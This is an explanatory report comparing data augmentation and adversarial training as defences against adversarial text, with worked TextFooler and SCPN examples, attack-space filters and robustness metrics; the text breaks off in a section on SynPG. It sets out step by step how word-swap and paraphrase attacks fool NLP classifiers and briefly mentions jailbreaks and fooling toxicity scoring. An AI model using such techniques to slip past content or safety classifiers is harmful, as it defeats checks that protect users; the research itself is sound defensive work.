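# Data augmentation and adversarial training as defences against adversarial text: how far each depends on human-designed rules

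## What is an adversarial text, and what do the two defences do about it?

An adversarial text is one that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it, although a human reader would judge it as before. The alteration may be a misspelling, a synonym, a rephrased sentence or an added remark. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers showed in 2004 that linear spam classifiers had this weakness, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to mislead neural networks. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang extended the idea to neural networks that read text.

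Data augmentation and adversarial training both defend a model by changing what it trains on. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training texts, made without regard to where the model currently fails. Adversarial training searches for the alterations that most reduce the model's performance and trains on those. In both cases, someone has to decide which alterations are allowed, and it matters a great deal whether the protection extends to alterations nobody anticipated.

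Much of the research concerns text classifiers. A classifier gives each label in a fixed set a probability and returns the most probable one, for instance "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The correct label for the review "A wonderful and touching movie" is positive, and any decent classifier will return it. A perturbation is a change to the input. Suppose someone changes the review to "A splendid and affecting picture" and the classifier now returns "negative". The writer still likes the film, so the correct label is still positive. The new text is therefore an adversarial example, meaning an input changed so that its correct label stays the same but the classifier's output becomes wrong.

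An adversarial text must still deserve its original label after it has been changed, a requirement called label preservation. Attacks don't always meet it. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, examined the output of TextFooler, a popular synonym-swapping attack, and found a review in which it had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing". A model that changes its prediction for that sentence is correct. Label preservation is harder to achieve in text than in images. An attacker can add noise to a photograph of a pig until a classifier labels it an airliner, and people will see no difference, but any change to a text is visible. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source library of text attacks, describes the two standards researchers use instead. The altered text should look nearly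 the same as the original, as with a typo, or mean the same, as with a paraphrase.

Most attacks fall into one of four perturbation families:

- Character edits insert, delete, swap or replace letters and punctuation: "A wondreful and touching movie."
- Word edits mostly exchange words for synonyms: "A wonderful and moving film."
- Sentence edits reword the whole: "This movie touched me, and it was wonderful."
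- Inserted text leaves the original standing and puts something irrelevant beside it: "A wonderful and touching movie. The trailer before it was awful."

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) counts insertions among the sentence-level attacks. Insertions should be treated as a separate family, because they keep every word of the original and the added text causes the error. Cruder edits can also be effective. The same survey mentions that extra full stops and spaces were enough to lower the toxicity scores from Google's Perspective service.

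The same scheme applies to chat models, although they don't choose from a short list of labels. The correct response to a harmful request is a refusal, and the equivalent of an adversarial example is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model complies anyway.

### The two objectives

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters until its loss is small. The loss grows as the model's answer gets worse, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on a positive review, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives 0.3, the loss is about 1.20. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the unaltered training texts. Both defences include altered texts in this average, but they choose those texts differently.

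Data augmentation minimises an average over altered copies:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q(x'\mid x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta;x',y)\,\big]$$

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst permitted copy:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta;x',y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an original text, $y$ its correct label and $x'$ an altered version. $D$ is the distribution of labelled texts, of which the training set is a sample, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over whatever its subscript describes. $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. The distribution $q(x'\mid x,y)$ gives the probability that the augmentation procedure turns $x$ into $x'$. The attack space $S(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the designer allows, and "max" selects the one on which the current model has the highest loss. Both formulas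 keep the old label $y$ for the altered text, so both train the model on a wrong label if the alteration has changed the correct one.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) gives the same two formulas for images, where an alteration is a small vector added to the pixels. Text has nothing halfway between "movie" and "film", so the second formula needs a set of discrete alternatives. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) gives that version, taken from work on malware detection, where $S(x)$ contains only the changes to a malicious program that leave it working. Practitioners usually train on the unaltered texts too. For example, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) gives equal weight to the loss on original texts and the loss on adversarial ones.

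Neither formula specifies $q$ or $S$, which have to come from something else, such as a synonym list, a paraphrasing model, a prompt, or a filter that removes bad candidates. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, require every text drawn from $q$ to share the original's true label, and they call the design of $q$ critical. For film reviews, they used back-translation, in which one system translates the review from English into French and another translates it back, with some randomness to vary the wording. Back-translation does not use the label; the $y$ in $q(x'\mid x,y)$ is there for generators that take the label as input. For the worst-case formula, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, note that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain. They were writing about images,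 where distance in pixel values at least offers a default.

### Sixty-four versions of one review

The gap between an average and a maximum is easiest to see in a space small enough to list. Let three words of the review be replaceable, with four options each, the original word included:

| Original | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| wonderful | marvellous, superb, splendid |
| touching | moving, poignant, affecting |
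| movie | film, picture, feature |

That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions, of which 63 are altered. Suppose that exactly one altered version, "A splendid and affecting picture," fools the model. Someone who augments the training data with four different altered versions, chosen at random, includes that version with probability 4/63, or about 6%. A search through all 63 always finds it.

More draws would help, but averaging the losses also dilutes the effect of any bad version they find. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on the 62 harmless versions and 0.3 on the bad one. The average loss over all 63 is then 0.12. Raising the 0.3 to 0.9 would lower that average only to 0.11, but it would lower the loss on the worst version from 1.20 to 0.11. Training on the second objective therefore pushes the model strongly to fix this error, while training on the first barely does.

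The worst case is not always the right target. Robey and colleagues consider adversarial training overly conservative because it can sacrifice ordinary performance for very rare inputs. They propose a compromise in which a model may fail on a small share of perturbations without penalty. With a tolerance of 2%, a model could fail on the single bad version of the review, because it is only 1.6% of the altered versions. That seems sensible if the alterations come from hurried typists, but less so if they come from an attacker who can query the model repeatedly and will look for exactly that version.

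Real attack spaces are rarely this small. The number of versions is roughly the number of options per word raised to the power of the number of replaceable words. Ivgi and Berant estimate about 28 versions for an average sentence in SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, but 2.27 × 10⁶⁴ for an average review in IMDB, where texts are about 240 words long. That is too many to enumerate, so in practice a search method approximates the "max". A common one is greedy: try every single-word swap, keep the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, and repeat from there. On the 64-version review this takes at most 9 + 6 + 3 = 18 trials, but it misses the bad version if "superb" lowers confidence most as the first swap, because greedy search never goes back to try "splendid". Adversarial training therefore uses the worst text the search found, which may not be the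 worst in the space.

### A confusion of names

Tsipras and colleagues describe a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, one that always adds the copy that most confuses the model. The view is partly right, since both methods add altered texts, but it has led researchers to use the terms inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues treat data augmentation as a branch of adversarial training. So do Goyal and colleagues, whose section on "adversarial training by data augmentation" includes paraphrase networks and other text generators as well as attacks guided by the model's own errors. *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP* (2021) instead treats "adversarial data augmentation" as one of several kinds of augmentation. Ivgi and Berant use "augmentation" for everything, including the method that most people would call adversarial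 training.

Sources still disagree about what counts as adversarial training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies the term to training on paraphrases, on rudimentary text manipulations, and on attacks that follow the model's gradients. NIST defines it more strictly, as training on adversarial examples that are generated iteratively during training and given their correct labels. *SecPO* (2026), a defence against prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a language model reads), is stricter still and requires each training step to attack the current version of the model. A claim that "adversarial training improves robustness" may therefore come from an experiment in which nobody searched for the model's errors.

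This report distinguishes the two defences by whether the model's loss has any influence on which altered texts go into training. Data augmentation means training on extra, altered copies of the examples, produced without searching for the model's errors. Adversarial training means training on altered inputs chosen because they raise the model's loss. These meanings apply even where a paper calls its own method by the other name.

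Adversarial training selects examples because the model handles them badly, and augmentation does not, though both can draw their candidates at random. If we draw four versions of the review at random and train on all of them, that is augmentation. If we instead run the model on each and train only on the one it handles worst, that is adversarial training with a weak search. Paraphrases are also augmentation unless someone keeps them because the model handles them badly.

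Adversarial training can also be either offline or online. Offline training, as Ivgi and Berant describe it, has three steps: train a model, attack it once to collect altered examples, then train a new model on the original and altered examples together. Online training generates new examples throughout training by attacking the current model. In Ivgi and Berant's version, these examples make up half of every batch (the handful of texts used for one parameter update). Some methods fall between the two. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* attacks the model before each epoch, or full pass through the data, because the attack and the training would not fit on one graphics processor together. This is a borderline case, but it counts as online here because the attacks are repeated as the model changes.

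Timing matters because a model's weaknesses shift as it learns. An offline attack might find "A splendid and affecting picture" and add it to the training data. The new model gets that sentence right but may get "A superb and poignant feature" wrong, even though the old model got it right. Only an attack on the new model would reveal this error. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters in practice, given the computation required to attack throughout training.

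### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Three measures recur in those experiments. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data. Robust accuracy, also called accuracy under attack, is the share of all test examples that the model answers correctly and continues to answer correctly whatever changes a given attack tries. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the model answer incorrectly.

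TextAttack gives an example with 200 film reviews, an older type of neural network called an LSTM, and an attack that edits characters. The model misclassified 43 of the unaltered reviews, so its clean accuracy was 157/200, or 78.5%. Attacking a text the model already gets wrong is pointless, so the attack ran only on the other 157 and succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still classified the remaining 29 correctly, so its robust accuracy was 29/200, or 14.5%. Attack success rate is measured over the 157 reviews attacked and robust accuracy over all 200. This difference often causes confusion, because two models with the same attack success rate can have quite different robust accuracy if one had higher clean accuracy.

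High clean accuracy does not guarantee high robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which the two must conflict. One feature is hard for an attacker to change but agrees with the label only 95% of the time. Many other features are individually weak and easy for an attacker to shift, but together they predict the label almost perfectly. Any classifier that reaches 99% clean accuracy on this task must rely on the weak features, so its robust accuracy can be at most 19%. The proof applies only to this invented distribution, and how far real text behaves the same way remains an open question.

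Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. An attack that tried four random versions of the 64-version review would miss the flaw about 94% of the time, and the review would then count as safe. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure for the whole attack space. Ivgi and Berant tighten the bound by attacking each text with two search methods, allowing up to 2,000 runs of the model, and counting the text as safe only if both fail. Under that test, an ordinarily trained BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, had a clean accuracy of 93.4% on IMDB and a robust accuracy of 41.2%.

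## Which parts of an attack and a defence are designed by hand?

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the library of that name, divides an attack into four parts. The goal function defines success, for instance as the classifier returning any wrong label. The transformation proposes altered texts, such as every version with one word swapped for a near-synonym. Constraints discard proposals that break some condition, such as a cap on the number of changed words. The search method picks which remaining versions to try on the model, and in what order.

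Two of these parts make up the attack space. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write it as

$$S(x) = \{\,T(x) \mid C_j(x, T(x)) \text{ holds for every } j\,\}$$

where $T$ is a transformation and each $C_j$ is a constraint. Data augmentation needs nothing else. TextAttack's augmentation tool takes the transformation and the constraints and leaves out the goal function and the search. Adversarial training uses all four parts, so it involves more design decisions, but in both defences the transformation and the constraints limit what the model can ever see in training.

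| Part | What a person settles | What a trained model may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | What counts as an error | For chat models, a judge that rates the response |
| Transformation | The kind of change, and any synonym list or typo rule | Word embeddings, a language model, a paraphraser |
| Constraints | Which conditions apply, and every threshold | A part-of-speech tagger, a sentence-similarity model |
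| Search method | The procedure and its budget | The attacked model's confidence scores |
| Training recipe | Copies per text, strength of the changes, timing | Usually nothing |
| Label | The assumption that the old one still holds | Usually nothing |

The choice of attack space can affect an attack's success more than the choice of search method. Yoo and colleagues ran the same search methods in three attack spaces against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews. Plain greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews when the synonyms came from word embeddings, 63.2% when they came from the thesaurus WordNet, and 93.2% when they came from HowNet, a database that groups words by shared units of meaning. The most successful search method, which keeps a population of 60 altered texts and recombines them, raised those figures to 47.2%, 74.9% and 96.6%, but needed 17 to 25 times as many runs of the model.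 Changing the space changed the success rate by up to 54 percentage points, while changing from greedy search to the most successful method added at most 12. The high success rate in the HowNet space does not make it a better attack, because, as Yoo and colleagues point out, a larger space is also a looser definition of a valid adversarial example.

### TextFooler, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became a standard attack both for testing models and for training them. Given "A wonderful and touching movie", it works as follows:

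1. Rank the words. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in "positive" falls. If it falls furthest without "wonderful", that word comes first. Then remove stop words such as "a" and "and" from the ranking.
2. Collect candidates. Take the 50 words whose embeddings lie closest to that of "wonderful", provided their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.)
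3. Filter by part of speech, so that an adjective replaces an adjective.
4. Filter by sentence similarity. Put each remaining candidate into the review, turn the whole text into one vector with a sentence encoder, and discard the candidate if the vector has moved too far.
5. Swap greedily. If any survivor changes the model's answer, use the one that keeps the sentence vector closest to the original's, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers confidence most and move to the next word in the ranking.

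On the 64-version review, this takes at most five deletions and nine swaps, or 14 runs of the model, compared with 18 for plain greedy search. Both methods can miss the bad version.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random instead of ranking them by importance, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Yoo and colleagues found much less benefit from ranking on MR. In their embedding-based search space, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time when words were ranked by deletion and 17.6% when the order was random. Their random version could keep swapping until it ran out of words, so ranking probably helped there mainly by reducing the number of swaps needed.

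The published description of TextFooler also leaves out several decisions that shape the attack space, though TextAttack's source code documents some of them. Jin and colleagues give a word-similarity threshold of 0.7, but TextAttack's developers found that the released program used 0.5. The part-of-speech filter lets nouns and verbs replace each other. The sentence check skips texts shorter than 15 words, so it would not apply to "A wonderful and touching movie". It also compares each version with the previous one rather than the original, so the meaning can drift over several swaps.

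Nobody seems to have designed the actual strictness of the original program's similarity filter, which results from a missing division by π in its formula. Without the division, the threshold of 0.5 allows an angle of up to about 29 degrees between two sentence vectors. With it, the same threshold would have allowed up to 90 degrees and excluded very little.

### What the defence adds

Turning an attack into training data requires more decisions. TextAttack users choose what share of each text to change and how many copies to make. One example in the TextAttack paper swaps 4% of the words and makes two copies. For adversarial training, users also choose how long to train on clean text before the first attack. TextAttack then replaces the original texts with adversarial versions and regenerates these periodically. Designers can also restrict the changes an attack may make before training on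 them, as Ivgi and Berant did with a stricter set of synonyms.

The rule for labelling altered texts is also designed by hand. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's output and gave each altered text the label of its original. They describe how this can go wrong in textual entailment, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" does not, so replacing "kid" with "girl" changes the correct answer. The same replacement would not change the correct label of most film reviews.

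Even a perfect synonym can change a text's correct label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Label preservation depends on the task, so no general-purpose synonym list can guarantee it.

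### Written rules and learned ones

Some human-designed rules are written out, such as a stop-word list, a thesaurus, or the sentence templates of the paraphrase generator SCPN. Others rely on a trained model. A person chooses the model and sets a limit, such as a minimum similarity or a maximum change to an embedding, but the effect of that limit depends on what the model learned.

*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) criticises earlier attacks for their complicated hand-made constraints and instead uses BERT to propose replacement words that fit the sentence. Some rules remain in TextAttack's version, which considers 48 candidates per word, changes at most 40% of the words, sets a minimum sentence similarity and leaves stop words unchanged. The bigger problem is that a word can fit a sentence without being a synonym, as "terrible" does when it replaces "wonderful" in "a wonderful movie".

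In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative, some original and some altered by one of nine word-level attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals but only 71.9% of the altered texts. For the three attacks that take their words from a masked language model (one that fills in blanks, like BERT), accuracy was 71.1%, 55.4% and 55.4%, while guessing would give 50%.

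Four attacks, including TextFooler, did not differ significantly from the originals, with figures between 84% and 88%. All four take their candidates from the same kind of embeddings, whose makers had adjusted them to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. The attacks also differ in other ways, so the embeddings may not fully explain the result. Still, the written knowledge about synonyms seems to have helped, and a language model's predictions of which words fit do not seem to have replaced it.

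Sentence encoders have a related weakness in handling antonyms. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) links this to their training, which mainly uses unlabelled text. This would make sense, since "good film" and "bad film" appear in similar contexts. Someone who requires a similarity of at least 0.9 probably wants to exclude antonyms, but the threshold may not do so. Paraphrasers have a similar limitation, because the rewordings they offer depend on the sentence pairs they learned from.

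With chat models, the goal function can also be learned. Deciding whether a jailbreak has worked means judging a long response, and researchers usually use another language model to do this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels and found that they considerably overstate attack success and, on average, do only slightly better than a coin flip. One reason is that attacks can produce garbled responses, unlike those the judges were trained on. A defence that used such a judge to select its training examples would treat many failed attacks as successes.

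### Why the filters matter

Changing one or two characters can change a prompt's meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes an attack on an image generator that could alter at most two characters of the prompt. It turned "bear" into "beer" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and the generator correctly drew what the new prompt described. The remedy was another rule, which forbids edits that create a new dictionary word.

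Morris and colleagues measured how much of TextFooler's success depends on lenient filters. They showed judges each original beside its altered version and asked them to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and texts from an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. An automatic checker also found more grammatical errors in half of TextFooler's texts than in their originals.

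*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* then used human judgements to choose stricter thresholds. The researchers first showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9. Keeping that threshold, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten judgements on each of 100 texts per level. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved, but individual judgements varied considerably. The paper's appendix reports that, on average, only 5.6 of the ten judges chose the most common answer.

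With these thresholds and a grammar check in place, the same search found far fewer successes:

| Dataset | Success with original filters | Success with stricter filters |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

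The word threshold reduced attack success the most. Removing it alone brought success back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check never added more than two points. Morris and colleagues also replaced TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic algorithm, which raised success on MR from 91.1% to 95.0% with the original filters and from 10.6% to 12.0% with the stricter ones. TextFooler had gained its reputation as the stronger attack because its constraints were looser.

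Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people still gave 85.9% of TextFooler's examples the original label, so it would be wrong to conclude that some 80% are mislabelled. A positive review can lose some of its meaning and still be positive, so the stricter filters must have rejected many texts whose labels were still correct. Other attacks may produce a larger share of bad examples. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that four common ways of substituting words produce many invalid replacements, which the usual filters are "highly insufficient" to detect.

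Stricter filters give a defence cleaner labels but fewer examples to train on. The original TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial texts from the 9,595 training reviews in MR, and the strict version produced 825. Morris and colleagues trained BERT on each set along with the original reviews. Only the larger set lowered clean accuracy, and only slightly, but neither set made the model significantly more robust. Jin and colleagues had reported that robust accuracy on the same dataset improved from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues trained five models per training set and found large differences between random starting points, so they suspect that the earlier gain came from a single lucky run.

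### Limiting how much may change

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, object to using one similarity threshold for every attack. A sentence full of typos may fail such a filter although any reader understands it. Their toolkit, RobTest, instead controls validity through the degree of perturbation. For deliberate typos, the degree is the share of characters edited, and for word edits it is the share of words changed. RobTest measures robustness at several degrees and combines the results, giving most weight to the mildest changes:

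$$V_1 = \theta_1, \qquad V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the model's score at the highest degree, later values of $\theta$ are its scores at successively lower degrees, and the last $V$ is the final score. With $\beta = 0.5$, the setting Chen and colleagues use, the mildest degree counts for half of the final score and the next for a quarter. At a degree of 0.05, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, withstood every typo variant that RobTest tried for 35.5% of film-review sentences. That share fell to 13.5% at 0.1 and to almost zero at 0.3 or above, giving a final score of 21.4.

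Chen and colleagues had three annotators judge the validity of 50 successful adversarial texts for each method and degree. A text was valid if it kept its label and the relevant meaning and was still comprehensible.

| Degree | Deliberate typos | Synonyms | Inflections (such as "watch" to "watched") | Added distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 44% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 20% | 100% | 94% |
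| 0.8 | 2% | 14% | 98% | 64% |

Validity falls as the degree of change rises, but the kind of change matters at least as much. Synonym attacks that changed one word in twenty were valid less than half the time, while inflection attacks that changed most of the words were nearly always valid. A limit on the degree of change can't prevent invalid sentiment attacks, because they tend to target the word that carries the sentiment and a single swap can reverse the meaning. Chen and colleagues show an attack that replaced "love" with "hate". For whole-sentence rewrites, RobTest calculates the degree from embedding similarity, so it relies again on the learned filter. Chen and colleagues call their method approximate and suggest that human validity scores could serve as weights in future.

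### How new is the test?

If a defence works only because its designers anticipated the attack, it should fail when the attack changes. How much we learn from changing the attack depends on which part we change.

The mildest change is to test with a search method that wasn't used in training. Suppose a model trains on versions of the film review that greedy search found, and a tester then searches the same 64 versions with a genetic algorithm. Failure would mean that the model had learned to handle only what greedy search tends to find. Success wouldn't show whether the defence depends on the synonym list, because the same list produced both the training and test texts.

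An unseen rule makes the same kind of change but takes its changes from a new source. For instance, a model trained on embedding neighbours might be tested on synonyms from WordNet. If it resists these too, its protection extends beyond the list it was trained on. How far it extends is less clear because the sources overlap. Any thesaurus lists "film" for "movie", so a careful tester would count how many of the test swaps could already have appeared in training. The constraints also need to stay comparable, because a looser filter can look like a failure to generalise.

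An unseen family is a different kind of change from those used in training, such as typos or an inserted sentence for a model trained on synonyms. Protection against a new family can't come from having covered the right words in training, so it is the best evidence an automatic attack can provide that a defence doesn't depend on its training rules. Failure is harder to interpret because some families are more damaging than others. Chen and colleagues found that the same model's robustness varied greatly from one kind of change to another. It is therefore useful to compare the defended model with an undefended one under the same attack.

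All of these tests still use changes that somebody thought of and programmed. Human attackers can improvise, so their attacks are the closest thing to one nobody anticipated, but this also makes them hard to study. RobTest leaves out human-made examples because its designers could not say precisely how they differ from ordinary text. People also don't reliably preserve meaning. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models were asked to reword truthful and deceptive statements to mislead a classifier while keeping the meaning. After a validity check, the researchers discarded 70 of 293 human attempts and none of the language models'.

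## How does syntactically controlled paraphrasing make training data?

Replacing words with synonyms does not change a sentence's structure, so it cannot turn the film-review sentence "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "In watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". From 2018 onwards, researchers trained neural networks to make such changes. The user supplies a sentence and the grammatical form it should take, and the network returns a paraphrase in roughly that form. Researchers used these networks both to attack classifiers and to augment the classifiers' training data.

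Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) introduced SCPN, the first network that learned syntactically controlled paraphrasing from examples, in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. Their first experiment, described in Iyyer's lecture slides *Paraphrase generation* (2020), used hand-written rules to label pairs of sentences by the change between them, such as active to passive. The rules were easy to write but captured too little variety. They could also pair sentences with different meanings. The example on the slide pairs "She drives home" with "She is driven home", in which someone else is driving.

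### Fifty million pairs and a parser

To learn paraphrasing, a network needs many pairs of sentences with the same meaning. No public collection was large enough, so Iyyer and colleagues used back-translation. Their data came from ParaNMT-50M, a set of over 50 million pairs built by machine-translating the Czech side of a Czech–English corpus into English. Each pair contains an English sentence from the corpus and the machine translation of its Czech counterpart. The slides show one pair whose meanings are close but not identical: "are you sure that's not a topic for you to discuss with your priest?" and "isn't that more a topic for your priest?"

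The pairs came without any description of how their grammar differed, and 50 million were too many to annotate by hand, so Iyyer and colleagues ran both sentences of every pair through the Stanford parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical tree. They used its faster, less accurate version because of the amount of data. For "She drove home.", the tree written on one line is (S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.)), where S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase, and the innermost codes for parts of speech. They then trained the network to produce the second sentence of each pair from the first sentence and the tree of the second. They also included every pair in reverse so that the network would not just learn the translation system's tendencies.

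Few users would want to write out a full tree for every paraphrase, so they supply a template, which is the top two levels of the tree. For example, "She drove home." and "The old dog next door barked all night." both have the template S → NP VP, followed by a full stop. A template therefore fixes the broad order of a sentence and leaves the rest open.

### One sentence through SCPN

The sentence about the suffering child comes from SST, the film-review collection, and SCPN's paraphrase of it fooled a classifier. The process has five steps:

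1. Parse the original. "There" is the noun phrase and everything after it is the verb phrase, so the template is S → NP VP.
2. Choose a target template. Here it is S → PP , NP VP, which asks for a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase.
3. Fill out the template. A second network, the parse generator, takes the original's tree and the target template and predicts a full tree. The opening phrase, for instance, needs room for a preposition, a verb ending in "-ing" and the child who suffers.
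4. Generate the sentence word by word, using the original for the content and the full tree for the order. The result is "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure."
5. Filter. Discard the paraphrase if it shares too few word sequences with the original (an n-gram overlap below 0.5) or if a sentence-embedding model gives the two a similarity below 0.7.

In step 4, one LSTM encodes the original sentence, another encodes the tree, and a third, the decoder, writes the output. The decoder updates its internal state at each word by

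$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}([\,w_{t-1};\; a_t;\; z_t\,])$$

where $w_{t-1}$ is the embedding of the previous output word, $a_t$ is a weighted average of the encoded original, and $z_t$ is a weighted average of the encoded tree. The decoder recalculates the weights for every word, so it can attend to the part of the tree it has reached. When Iyyer and colleagues removed $z_t$, the network mostly copied the original with a few words changed.

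SCPN uses a parse generator because, when given templates alone, it tended to produce short, formulaic sentences that lost the original meaning. The generator's trees matched the requested template 99.9% of the time, but the finished sentences matched it only 51.6% of the time. Plain back-translation, which can't be given a target form, produced the desired template for 11.1% of sentences.

Some templates don't suit some sentences. One template turns "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief", which is a fair paraphrase, but another produces "look at the time the thief comes". Crowdworkers who rated 100 filtered outputs judged 18.3% not to be paraphrases at all, close to the 17.7% for plain back-translation.

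### The 2018 experiment

Iyyer and colleagues tested the paraphrases with LSTM classifiers on two tasks, positive-or-negative sentiment on SST and entailment on SICK. SST sentences are often long and complicated. SICK consists of pairs of short, simple sentences, and they paraphrased only the first sentence of each pair. For each held-out example, SCPN produced paraphrases from ten templates they had drawn at random from the twenty most frequent in ParaNMT-50M. For comparison, they took the ten most probable outputs of plain back-translation.

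The researchers called an example broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly but got at least one paraphrase wrong. The broken rate is like the attack success rate, but is a share of all held-out examples. Crowdworkers labelled 100 of the successful paraphrases for each method and task, to check how many the original label still fitted. Finally, the researchers paraphrased the training sets, added the paraphrases with the original labels and retrained the classifiers.

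| Task and paraphraser | Successful paraphrases with the original label | Test accuracy before and after augmentation | Broken rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, SCPN | 77.1% | 83.1% → 83.0% | 41.8% → 31.4% |
| SST, back-translation | 68.1% | 83.1% → 82.3% | 20.2% → 20.0% |
| SICK, SCPN | 77.7% | 82.1% → 82.7% | 33.8% → 19.8% |
| SICK, back-translation | 81.0% | 82.1% → 82.0% | 20.4% → 11.2% |

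SCPN paraphrases broke far more examples than back-translations did. Training on them reduced the number of broken examples by a quarter on SST and about two fifths on SICK, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Training on back-translations gave a similar proportional reduction on SICK, but on SST it did not improve robustness and slightly lowered test accuracy. Iyyer and colleagues attribute this to back-translation's lack of grammatical variety, since it mostly swaps words and keeps the sentence structure.

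About 23% of the successful SCPN paraphrases no longer fit the original label, so some of the "errors" were correct answers. If that share holds for the whole SST set, valid paraphrases broke about 32% of examples before augmentation rather than 41.8%. The gain from augmentation is also harder to interpret, because training paraphrases kept their old labels even when their meaning had changed. A classifier could have lowered its broken rate partly by learning to give the old label to sentences that no longer fit it. The crowdworkers' check on the original attacks doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this.

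The word "adversarial" in the paper's title refers to the attack. The training paraphrases were data augmentation in the sense used here, because SCPN generated them without using the classifier. Iyyer and colleagues suggested that templates might one day be chosen based on the classifier's errors, which would turn the method into adversarial training.

### Which rules were left

SCPN removed the rules for individual grammatical changes, but people still chose the template depth, the pool of twenty templates and the ten drawn from it. They also set both filter thresholds, after looking at what different settings let through. The method relied on a parser, whose mistakes can produce a bad template and then a paraphrase with the wrong meaning. It also assumed that every paraphrase that passed the filters had the same label as the original sentence.

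Iyyer and colleagues used the same templates to augment the training data and to attack the retrained classifiers so, as they note, the results show robustness only to the templates SCPN used. They expected a larger and more carefully chosen set of templates to help against freer rewording, but they didn't test this. The classifiers were tested on new sentences that had been rearranged in the same ways as the training data. This is an easier test than any of the three grades of novelty described earlier, because the search, the rule and the family all stayed the same.

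### Learning without pairs

Paraphrase pairs are expensive to collect, and in many languages and specialist fields they are hard to find at all. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, removed the need for them with a system called SynPG. It splits each training sentence into an unordered list of its words and its grammatical tree, and learns to put the sentence back together from the two:

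$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid \bar{x},\, p_x,\, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

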